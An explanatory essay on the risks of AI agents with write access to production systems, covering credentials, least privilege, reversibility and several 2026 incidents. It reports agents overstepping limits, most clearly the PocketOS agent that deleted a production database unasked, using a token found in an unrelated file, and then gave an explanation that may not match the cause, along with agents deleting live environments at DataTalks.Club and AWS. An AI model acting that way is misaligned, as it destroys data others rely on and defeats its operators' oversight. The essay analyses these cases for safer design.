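# AI agents with write access to software and infrastructure: their risks compared with those of consumer-facing agents

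## What write access is and where such agents are used

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task a person has set, usually over many steps. Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces text for someone to read, an agent can also edit a file, run a command, send an email or place an order. Companies use agents to change the code, databases and cloud services their businesses run on, and members of the public use them to handle their mail, shopping and bills. Both uses are growing. Using download counts, Stein (2026) estimated in *How are AI agents used?* that tools that take actions, rather than look up or analyse information, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

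How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it has permission to change. Engineers call that permission write access.

### From a request to a changed database

Suppose a clerk at an online shop notices that parcels for Austria carry AU, the country code for Australia. The clerk asks the shop's agent to fix the code on the Austrian orders.

An ordinary program called the harness acts on the database at the model's request; the model has no direct access. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would work in much the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the clerk's sentence, a list of available tools with descriptions, and notes on matters such as which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission. The model then generates either a final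 reply or a tool call, which is a request for one action in a fixed format that the harness can interpret.

Here the first tool call might be a query for orders that have an Austrian postal address and the code AU. To run it, the harness has to log in to the database with a credential, which is a password, key or token that someone at the shop has stored where the harness can read it. The database checks what the holder of that credential may do, and returns 412 orders. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

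The model then requests a second tool call, a command that sets the code to AT on those 412 orders. A careless version would change every order marked AU, including correct ones from customers in Sydney. Depending on its settings, the harness either shows the command to the clerk for approval or runs it immediately. The database makes the change, the model produces a closing message and control returns to the clerk. This request took two tool calls, but one request to Codex can lead to hundreds, according to Bolin.

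A customer would notice only if the harness had logged in to the production database, the live one that customers or staff rely on. Firms commonly keep test copies as well, and the same command run on a test copy does not send a parcel. Sometimes only an address and a credential in a settings file distinguish the two.

### What counts as write access

Write access is permission to create, change or delete something outside the conversation. Computer security uses more specific terms. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists read, write, execute, append, modify, delete and create as examples of *access type*. In its broad sense, "write access" covers all of these except reading and executing, though executing is a complicated case.

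Write access is always to a particular resource, and an agent has it only when three conditions are met. A tool must exist that can make the change. The harness must carry out the call, perhaps after asking someone. And the system that holds the resource must accept the credential for that kind of change, which NIST's entry for *authorization* describes as a right or permission to access a resource. Different tools can give an agent access to the same files. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a dedicated Drive tool, gives login details to a browser tool, or gives access tokens to a tool that runs code.

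NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, based on a 2025 workshop of about 140 experts, divides tools into those that only read and those that change the state of something, with "constrained" writing in between. It classes "deep research" agents, which search the web and compile a report, as read-only. An agent that works through a web browser has constrained write access, and one that controls a whole computer has full write access. The scheme also records whether the agent works among trusted material or on the open internet, because that affects how easily an attacker can reach it.

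The line between reading and writing is less clear for tools that execute commands. Codex has a tool for running shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, and can use it to print a file or erase it. An observer can't tell from the tool's name which will happen, so some systems label their tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has one label for tools that only read and another for tools that may destroy something. A program that follows the standard must assume that an unlabelled tool writes and may destroy something. But the labels are only hints, and the protocol doesn't prevent someone from publishing a tool that is marked read-only but deletes files. Its maintainers tell developers to use network controls or sandboxes (sealed-off environments in which a program can do little harm) for real guarantees.

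An instruction in the prompt is an even weaker way to withhold write access, since it leaves all three conditions in place. Tetrate, a software vendor, reports that it runs an agent to investigate cloud spending on live accounts, using a credential that permits only listing and describing resources. The company considers the alternative, a prompt asking the model not to modify anything, nearly worthless against attacks, model confusion or bugs. That may be a little harsh, since models follow such instructions most of the time, but the company is right about permission, because an agent told not to write still has write access.

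An agent that only suggests a change doesn't need write access. If the model prints a corrected command in a chat window and the clerk runs it in the database under the clerk's own login, the data changes just as it would if the agent had run the command, but the agent had no write access to it. OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, can work in a way that falls between suggesting changes and making them. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, where it can write code for an app, test it and leave working changes for a person to review. The dot writes freely on that computer, but as long as it holds no credential for the live app, the app changes only when the person puts the code there.

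An agent that must ask for approval before making a change already has write access, and one click lets the change go ahead. If a user tires of clicking and turns the prompts off, the agent can make changes without asking, using the tools and credentials it already has.

That switch changes the agent's autonomy, meaning how long it acts without a person stepping in. People often confuse autonomy with write access, but an agent can have either without the other. A deep-research agent may work unsupervised for a long stretch and change nothing outside its own report. The agent in the shop could have a credential that lets it delete the entire order history and still have to ask before every command. Stein attributes autonomy to how the system is configured, and the range of possible actions to its tools. Voice assistants such as Alexa check with the user at most steps, whereas a user can set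 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out a long series of actions from a single prompt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes autonomy one condition for inclusion and "write access to a computer" part of another.

### Who uses the agent, and what it may change

By this definition, consumer agents also have extensive write access. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Sending an email creates a message in another person's inbox that the sender can't reliably take back, and a purchase creates an order and moves money. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user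 approves, starts a refund request. According to Meta, its rival agent Muse can also book travel and sell a car, as reported in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026).

The two settings differ in what the agent changes, who owns it, and who depends on it. A private mailbox belongs to the person instructing the agent, who bears most of the loss if the agent empties it. The order database belongs to the shop, not to the clerk who typed the request, and the customers who depend on it for their parcels have probably never heard of the agent.

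Who uses an agent and what it is allowed to change are separate questions. People merge them because the answers often go together, but one doesn't determine the other. Four cases cover most agents now in use.

The simplest kind of agent with write access is one that staff use on company systems. HubSpot Breeze, for example, lets a business set up agents that work on its customer records. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze asks for human approval by default when someone sets up an agent, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without approval.

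Some products that anyone can buy also change the buyer's production systems. On Replit, a person with no training in programming can describe an app, have an agent build it, and put it online for paying customers. The user is a member of the public, but the app runs on a live database.

Personal agents such as dots work on private accounts. Customer-service agents talk to the public but belong to a firm, which can keep their permissions very narrow. For example, a retailer that builds one on Salesforce's Agentforce platform might let it look up an order and open a complaint, but leave refunds to staff. Both kinds of agent are consumer-facing, since members of the public use them or deal with them in their private affairs, but only the personal agent can act freely in someone's mailbox.

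| Case | Who gives the instructions | What the agent may change | Who else depends on it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agent | Employees | The firm's records, code or cloud services | Colleagues and customers | HubSpot Breeze |
| Building product sold to the public | Anyone who signs up | The user's own production systems | The user's customers | Replit |
| Personal agent | A private person | That person's mail, files, orders and accounts | Family, correspondents, sellers | OpenAI's dots |
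| Customer-service agent | A firm's customers | A few entries in the firm's records, or nothing | Staff who rely on those entries | An agent built on Agentforce |

The cases describe uses, and one product can serve several. OpenAI sells dots to individuals and also switches them on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists debugging computer systems among their tasks, along with scheduling meetings and arranging travel. Knowing that someone uses a dot therefore reveals very little about what it can break, which depends on the accounts it can reach.

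For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Among the agents already in use or on trial, 52% mainly served a company's own employees, 40% served outside customers and 8% served other software. Pan and colleagues found respondents largely through their professional networks, and they warn against reading the figures as fixed measures of how common each practice is. Teams said they deploy to their own staff first because errors have milder consequences there and a person is more often available to check.

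That is sensible when the agent drafts something and a colleague reads it before anything happens. Many of the agents in the study worked roughly this way, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a human stepped in. It doesn't carry over to a staff agent that can write to production, because even though the user works for the company, the people who lose their orders are outside it.

### Two meanings of "internal"

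Internal deployment, in the ordinary sense, means that an organisation's own staff use an agent on the organisation's own systems. A hospital that gives its billing department an agent has an internal deployment, and so does the shop with the Austrian parcels. Pan and colleagues count employees as users in this sense.

People who write about regulating AI companies usually mean something narrower by "internal use". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to an AI developer's use of models it has not released, and of released models it runs in-house with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Its main example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. For those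 six weeks, only people inside the company or with its permission could observe the model at work. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use the term for developers, and require them to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

An engineer at an AI company who uses an unreleased model to edit training code falls under both meanings, while the hospital falls under only the ordinary one. Confusing the two leads to bad inferences because the systems within reach are so different. Inside an AI company, they can include the infrastructure that trains the next model, the tests that check its safety, and the weights (the files of numbers that make up the model). The literature on AI developers also has a different focus. Delaney and colleagues deal with models that misbehave on their own initiative and employees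 who misuse them, and they expressly exclude incompetence, such as wrong code from a model that wasn't capable enough for the task. Evidence of that kind is little help in estimating how often an ordinary company's agent will wreck a database by mistake.

### A coding agent on a home laptop

A hobbyist who runs Codex on a home laptop to build a program that sorts holiday photographs is a fair test of these definitions, because the tool is professional and the setting is private.

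The agent has write access because it edits files on the disk, using the hobbyist's own login as its credential. No production system is involved as long as only the hobbyist relies on the program, and there is no internal deployment in either sense because there is no organisation. The agent is consumer-facing, since a member of the public is using it in their private affairs. It therefore belongs with the personal agents, even though a software firm may use the same agent on its live servers. If it deletes the photographs, the hobbyist who made the request bears the loss.

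Suppose the hobbyist also looks after the booking site of a local tennis club, and the key to the site's cloud account is in a settings file on the same laptop. If the agent can read that file and connect to the internet, it has write access to a production system that other people own and depend on, even though nobody has installed anything and the hobbyist may have forgotten the key was there. Codex can confine its own shell tool to certain folders, but Bolin points out that this confinement doesn't cover tools the user adds from elsewhere, which have to supply their own protection.

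Free software is harder to classify. If the hobbyist publishes the photo sorter and a few thousand strangers install it, the files on the laptop are still private property, and an edit to them harms nobody else until the next version is released. So the agent can change something that others depend on only if it is allowed to publish that version itself, rather than leaving that to the hobbyist.

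## How far a change reaches and whether it can be undone

The same command from the same agent can lose a hobbyist some holiday photographs or a shop its order history. The size of the loss depends mostly on reach and reversibility, which are both outside the model. Reach, which engineers call "blast radius", is how many people and systems one action can affect. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effect, and how much time, money and work that takes. An agent that deletes a table in a test copy of a database affects no customers. If it deletes the live table and someone restores it within five minutes, most customers won't notice.

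### A formula for the loss

A rough formula shows how reach and reversibility combine:

loss = N × d × u + C

N is the number of people or firms the action affects, d is the damage each would suffer if nothing were recovered, and u is the share of that damage that nobody recovers. C is the cost of the outage, including missed sales and staff hours spent on repairs.

Suppose the agent at the online shop with the Austrian parcels deletes the whole table of 20,000 open orders. Each lost order would cost about $30 in refunds and replacement parcels. The shop backs up its database every night, and 2% of the open orders have come in since the last backup. The unrecovered damage is 20,000 × $30 × 0.02, or $12,000. Restoring the backup takes six hours, and at $1,500 an hour in missed sales that adds $9,000, for a total of $21,000.

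The same deletion costs $600,000 plus $108,000 if there is no backup and rebuilding takes three days, but only about $250 if someone presses an undo button after ten minutes.

Because N and u are multiplied, a small value of one can offset a large value of the other. If the agent deleted only the 412 Austrian orders and the shop had no backup at all, the unrecovered damage would be $12,360, almost the same as if it deleted all 20,000 orders and the shop had a backup from last night.

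The outage cost, by contrast, grows with every hour of waiting, even if every record is eventually restored. Some damage also depends on timing. A booking restored on Monday is little use to a customer who needed a car on Saturday, so u has to measure damage rather than files.

The formula also leaves out speed, which determines whether a person has time to notice an action and stop it before it becomes final. If an agent emails 20,000 customers one by one, its owner may be able to stop it after the first few complaints, which lowers N. A single delete command gives the owner no such chance unless the system that receives it waits a while before deleting anything.

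### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how the company lost its database. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.

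To do that, the agent needed a credential for Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also be used to delete production data. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database and the backups that Railway's backup feature had made of it.

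When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That would be a mistake about reach, though the reply isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, ServiceNow's write-up of an interview with Crane, warns that an agent can give an articulate explanation that has no causal connection to what happened. ServiceNow is a software vendor that sells a product for controlling agents, but the warning is sound.

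The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so every booking and account created since then was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who were no longer in the database.

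The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote his post on Saturday, put the deletion on the previous afternoon, and described 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database also give 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies Saturday 25 April by calling Sunday 26 April the day after the incident.

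Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were working again by then, but with large gaps in their records. Service was therefore completely down for less than 30 hours, while the data stayed incomplete for about two days. Many retellings misread his statement as a "30-hour outage", including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary.

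Accounts of how much data came back also conflict, mainly because some cover events only up to Saturday, but Railway most likely recovered all of it. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months. As late as 4 May, Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, still described the three-month-old backup as the means of recovery. But Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer is "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and he had little reason to be generous to the company, having publicly attacked it and contacted lawyers a day earlier.

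Railway could restore the data because it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Leib quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Most of the wait happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket, a Railway spokesperson told Chandler.

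In the formula, the unrecovered share of the data was close to zero, and nearly all the damage came from the two days without the data. The rental firms did emergency work by hand, and their customers waited at counters. Even a complete restoration must have left some cleanup, since the firms had presumably taken new bookings over the weekend.

A delay before deletion would have prevented most of this. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Crane publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes, which was too late because the deletion took nine seconds, but would have been well within a 48-hour delay. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

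Whether a deletion can be undone can depend heavily on details that few users would think to check, as the cases of two other Railway customers show. In a help request titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Eleven days later, the agent at PocketOS made the same kind of deletion request, and Railway recovered the data.

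After the PocketOS case, docrocket-mad asked Railway for a similar rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the database had wiped the bookings, customer records and financial records of a children's science education business, which had no backups in Railway's dashboard. Railway said no. It had safeguards for the loss of a whole volume, but this volume was intact and only its contents were gone. The business had to try to reconstruct its records from the database's log. An agent that deletes a whole volume may therefore do less lasting harm than one that empties the tables on it, although deleting the volume looks much worse.

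### Backups that disappear with the data

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, had a similar escape two months before PocketOS did. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how the platform's database was deleted at about 11 p.m. on 26 February. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site into the same setup as the course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart. As a result, a mistake with the new site could also affect the course platform.

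Both sites depended on Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind. With no record of what existed, Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates. He then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

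While the agent worked on that, he copied the old state file to the new machine. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with it. The agent then said it would remove the resources with Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner. Because the old state file was in place, the command removed the database, the network and the servers behind the course platform. With the current file, the same command would have removed only some duplicates.

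Grigorev was at the keyboard and had time to object, but the plan sounded logical to him, so he let it go ahead. Speed mattered less here than at PocketOS, because he didn't realise anything was wrong and had no reason to step in.

AWS had been taking a snapshot of the database every night, and the destroy command deleted these snapshots too. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot he couldn't see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. He had been working out a recovery plan for the course then running, but says the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

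At both companies, the backups that the owner relied on were deleted at the same moment as the data, which was recovered from a copy that the owner couldn't see. It would be unwise to count on such a copy. A backup reduces the risk only if it survives the accident that destroys the original. With a 1% yearly chance of an accidental deletion and a 5% chance that a separate backup is unusable, the yearly chance of losing both is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If one command deletes both, the chance is 1%, the same as with no backup.

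An AI agent supposedly deleted the whole edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition that was due to start on 22 November 2026, and no hidden copy turned up. Many hundreds of days of work were supposedly lost. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a 14 October report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, which cited sources who said that the production company, Mastiff, had let the agent into its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

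The report that an AI agent deleted an upcoming season of a Swedish reality TV series has not held up. TV4's programme director first said that the cause was the "human factor" and not an agent acting independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, rightly observed that this does not rule out AI altogether. TV4 then investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 is not a neutral party, but its finding is on the record, while the claim that an agent was responsible rests on unnamed sources. The case should therefore not be counted as an example of damage by an agent.

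The case still helps us think about reversibility, which doesn't depend on who caused the loss. The backup had failed, so the edited episodes were gone, but the raw footage survived. The producers can remake the season by editing the footage again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

| Case | Did an agent do it? | Backups the owner relied on | What came back | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
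| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | Yes | On the same volume as the data; also a three-month-old copy | All the data, from the host's separate backups | About two days |
| DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026 | Yes, with the owner watching | Nightly snapshots, which the same command deleted | All the data, from a snapshot only AWS could see | 24 hours |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, reported 14 October 2026 | No, according to TV4 | One backup, which failed | Nothing of the edit; the raw footage survived | Months of re-editing |

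### One loss of $500,000 or 10,000 losses of $50

An agent that destroys a company's database might cause a loss of $500,000, even after every attempt at recovery. Ten thousand personal agents would cause the same total loss if each lost its user $50, perhaps by ordering the wrong thing from a shop that doesn't take returns. Few people would consider the two situations equally bad, and they call for different responses.

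If a million people use a consumer-facing agent and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $50, about 10,000 of them will lose it each year, for a total of about $500,000. Provided the mistakes are independent, that total hardly varies. Its standard deviation is $50 × √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $5,000, so in 19 years out of 20 the total would fall between roughly $490,000 and $510,000. A company with a 1% yearly chance of losing its database would typically go decades without a loss and then lose $500,000 at once.

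But personal agents from one provider run on the same models and software, so their mistakes may well not be independent. A bad update could cause all 10,000 losses in a day. If the correlation between any two users' losses is ρ, the standard deviation of the total for n users is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the losses were independent. With a million users and a ρ of only 0.01, that factor is about 100, and the standard deviation rises from $5,000 to about $500,000, which is as large as the average yearly total.

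One fault has already reached many consumers at once. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions an Instagram support chatbot that let hackers take over thousands of accounts.

Who bears the loss also differs. The $500,000 falls on one company, which may not survive it. If it fails, its staff lose their jobs and its customers lose a supplier, and the total doesn't include those losses. Most people can absorb a loss of $50, though it is serious for someone who has $60 left until payday. A refund repairs most of the harm to a user, but compensation that arrives a year later won't restore a company that has already gone bankrupt.

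An insurer can predict 10,000 small independent losses very accurately, but no one would sell a policy against them, because a claims handler's time would cost more than the $50 at stake in each. It would make more sense for the agent's provider to cover them, by refunding users automatically and adding 50 cents a year to the price. Losing the database is the sort of large, rare loss that businesses do insure. At a 1% chance per year, the fair premium would be $5,000 plus the insurer's costs. But nobody knows whether the chance is 1%, since agents of this kind have only a short history. An insurer that covered a thousand companies using the same agent would also face the correlation problem again, with much larger sums.

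The most neglected difference is probably the chance that anyone notices a mistake. Crane knew within minutes that his database was gone, and Grigorev found out when he saw that the course platform was down. A user who loses $50 may never check the bank statement, or may blame the shop. Users who do notice each see one small mistake, and only the provider can see all 10,000. Late discovery also makes mistakes harder to reverse, because undo periods start when the action happens. A 48-hour window doesn't help with an order that the user finds on next month's bill.

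The contrast is less sharp when an agent quietly corrupts data, because people may not notice the damage as quickly as they would notice the destruction of a live system. If the shop's agent had also put AT on the Sydney orders, the website would have kept working, and the first sign of trouble might have been a parcel arriving in Vienna.

### Does infrastructure always carry the higher stakes?

An agent with access to infrastructure usually puts more at stake than one that handles somebody's private affairs, because N is so much larger. But if u is nearly zero, the total harm can still be less than in a single case where d is enormous and u is 1.

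Suppose a personal agent gives someone's new address to the violent former partner they moved away from. Only one person is affected, but restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure. This is clearly worse than PocketOS's weekend incident, which harmed a great many people temporarily. Putting a dollar figure on d is also hard in such a case, so the formula works better for comparing losses of data and money than for comparing harm to people's safety.

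Private files can be just as hard to recover. One of the earlier complaints about Cursor that Crane collected came from a user who had asked it to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, the operating system and personal data. Railway and AWS had copies of their customers' databases that the customers didn't know about, but a laptop has no such copies unless its owner has set up backups.

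However, companies hold their customers' private information, so an agent inside a company can also do irreversible harm, and to far more people. For example, an agent might be able to publish a table of 100,000 customers' addresses. SiliconANGLE also mentions an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user data for two hours. Ending such an exposure does not remove copies that someone has already made.

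That reply supports the narrower claim, which seems right, that the worst thing an agent could do with broad write access to a large company's production systems is worse than the worst thing one personal agent could do to its user. It doesn't follow that any given staff agent is more dangerous than any given personal one. For example, an agent that can only edit the canteen menu has write access to a company system that hundreds of people read, but a mistake there would only misinform some of them about lunch.

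## Whose permissions the agent uses and who is at fault

The credential an agent's harness presents determines whether the agent can edit only the canteen menu or the entire order database. Someone issued that credential, often for a different purpose.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

In the simplest arrangement, an engineer starts the agent in a window where they are already logged in, and every command it issues runs under the engineer's name and permissions. The servers can't distinguish the agent's commands from the engineer's, and people who read the server logs later can't either, unless the harness keeps its own record.

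A company can instead create a service account, which is a login for a program. The agent then has its own name in the logs, and an administrator chooses what it may do. But one service account often serves all the agent's users, so it tends to end up with every permission any of them might need.

An agent may also find a credential, as the one at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for keys, network connections and system rights that happen to be present where an agent runs and that its commands pick up automatically. An agent can even act through credentials it does not hold. Many firms have a pipeline, an automatic process that tests new code and installs it on the live servers. An agent in a sealed container with no credential for those servers can still change them if it can start the pipeline,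 which has one.

The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Goel tested it on a small scale with an agent built on GPT-5.1, running each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with it. When the task required only reading and writing files, the unprotected agent still used its more powerful command-line tool in four of the ten runs. When Goel left secret keys in the agent's environment, they leaked in all ten runs. Both counts fell to zero when Goel removed the command-line tool and the keys.

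Ten runs with one model aren't enough to estimate how often agents leak keys at work. The zero results are more informative because an agent can't leak a key that isn't there, however the model behaves.

Least privilege is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance what the task will be. Correcting the country code on 412 Austrian orders, for example, requires only permission to read the orders and change one column. An administrator could write a permission that narrow for this task, but couldn't write one beforehand for every request a clerk might type.

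### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if it lends its authority to someone who lacks it. Suppose a company gives all its staff an agent that answers questions from the company's files, using a service account that can open every folder. A warehouse worker who isn't allowed to open the personnel folder asks the agent what the regional managers earn. The harness sends the file server a request with the agent's credential. The server accepts the credential and returns the salary file, which the agent summarizes for the worker. This can happen without an attack because the request doesn't include the worker's identity.

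Goel describes the same problem with source code, which a developer without direct access can get through the company's agent. A stolen password also becomes more useful to a thief, who can take over a junior employee's account and ask for whatever the agent can reach. If the agent has write access, a clerk who isn't allowed to issue refunds may be able to have the agent issue one.

One solution is for the agent to act on behalf of whoever is asking. The harness presents a token that carries that user's own rights, and the file server refuses the request just as it would have refused the warehouse worker in person. This stops the agent from lending out authority, but it also gives the agent everything the user may do, and an engineer may be allowed to delete a production system. The agent's permissions should therefore be the overlap of two sets:

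agent's permissions = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the task needs)

An agent that uses a shared service account can have permissions its user lacks. An agent that runs under the user's own account stays within that user's permissions but can still do far more than the task needs, which seems to be what happened at Amazon in December 2025.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times first reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, AWS engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused the interruption. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called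 such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Two people normally have to sign off on a change, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Yet The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agent had its operator's level of permissions and that peer review was not mandatory. Both accounts can be true if the sign-off was a working rule that the system didn't enforce for changes made under an engineer's own permissions.

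In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon had received no customer inquiries about it. It had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

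Both sides may be mostly right. Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration to compare with the 13 hours. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

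Amazon's explanation leaves unclear whether a person approved the deletion, which matters for judging fault. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action, but that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". Broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro's request for authorization didn't prevent it. Either Kiro asked and a person said yes, much as Grigorev let the destroy command go ahead at DataTalks.Club, or somebody had set Kiro to work without asking. In the first case, the person's mistake was approving a bad plan. In the second, it was letting Kiro act without anyone reviewing the plan.

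The outage was small, but headlines about a "13-hour AWS outage" make it easy to confuse with the one in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, and The Decoder names Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant, alongside Kiro. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident and said it did not affect a "customer-facing AWS service". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore disputes where the event happened, but does not deny that it happened. So little is known about this event that it adds almost nothing to the evidence on agents.

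### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site then had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one of them, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*. According to Fortune (2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems during one outage that month, which Amazon blamed on a software code deployment. Another outage, on 2 March, reportedly involved about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

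An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was written for. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, had also written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

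Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says in the same statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the inaccurate advice. NDTV, citing Business Insider, also links one outage to Amazon Q.

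According to the public record, AI contributed to one of these outages, and the deleted line is a reason to suspect that it contributed to more. But it would be wrong to blame agents for all of the week's outages. Even in the acknowledged case, no agent misused write access, because the tool gave advice and the engineer acted on it.

Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change. Both can be true if the reset covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved.

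### User error or AI error?

Amazon's defence of Kiro deserves a proper hearing, because any company whose agent breaks something can use it. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A person with the same permissions could have done the same thing.
2. The right access control would have stopped a person and an agent alike.
3. So the fault lies in the access control and not in the AI.

A person with the same credential could also have carried out the deletion, since the servers accept commands from whoever holds it. People do destroy live systems by accident, as when a Railway customer reported deleting the wrong production volume, but Kiro reportedly selected deletion as the best repair. An engineer might well have made the same choice on a test system, where deleting and rebuilding an environment is a routine fix, but on a live service most engineers would probably want to know first how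 long the rebuilding would take.

Amazon says its tools are no more prone to mistakes than people, according to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026). Testing that claim would require error rates for engineers and agents with the same tasks and permissions, and no such figures seem to be public. Even at equal error rates, agents would cause more accidents if they made more changes. Suppose one in 100,000 production changes destroys something. A firm whose engineers make 100,000 changes a year would average one such accident a year, but if agents made two million, it would average 20. The additional changes may be worth the additional accidents, but the firm would need controls built for 20 accidents a year.

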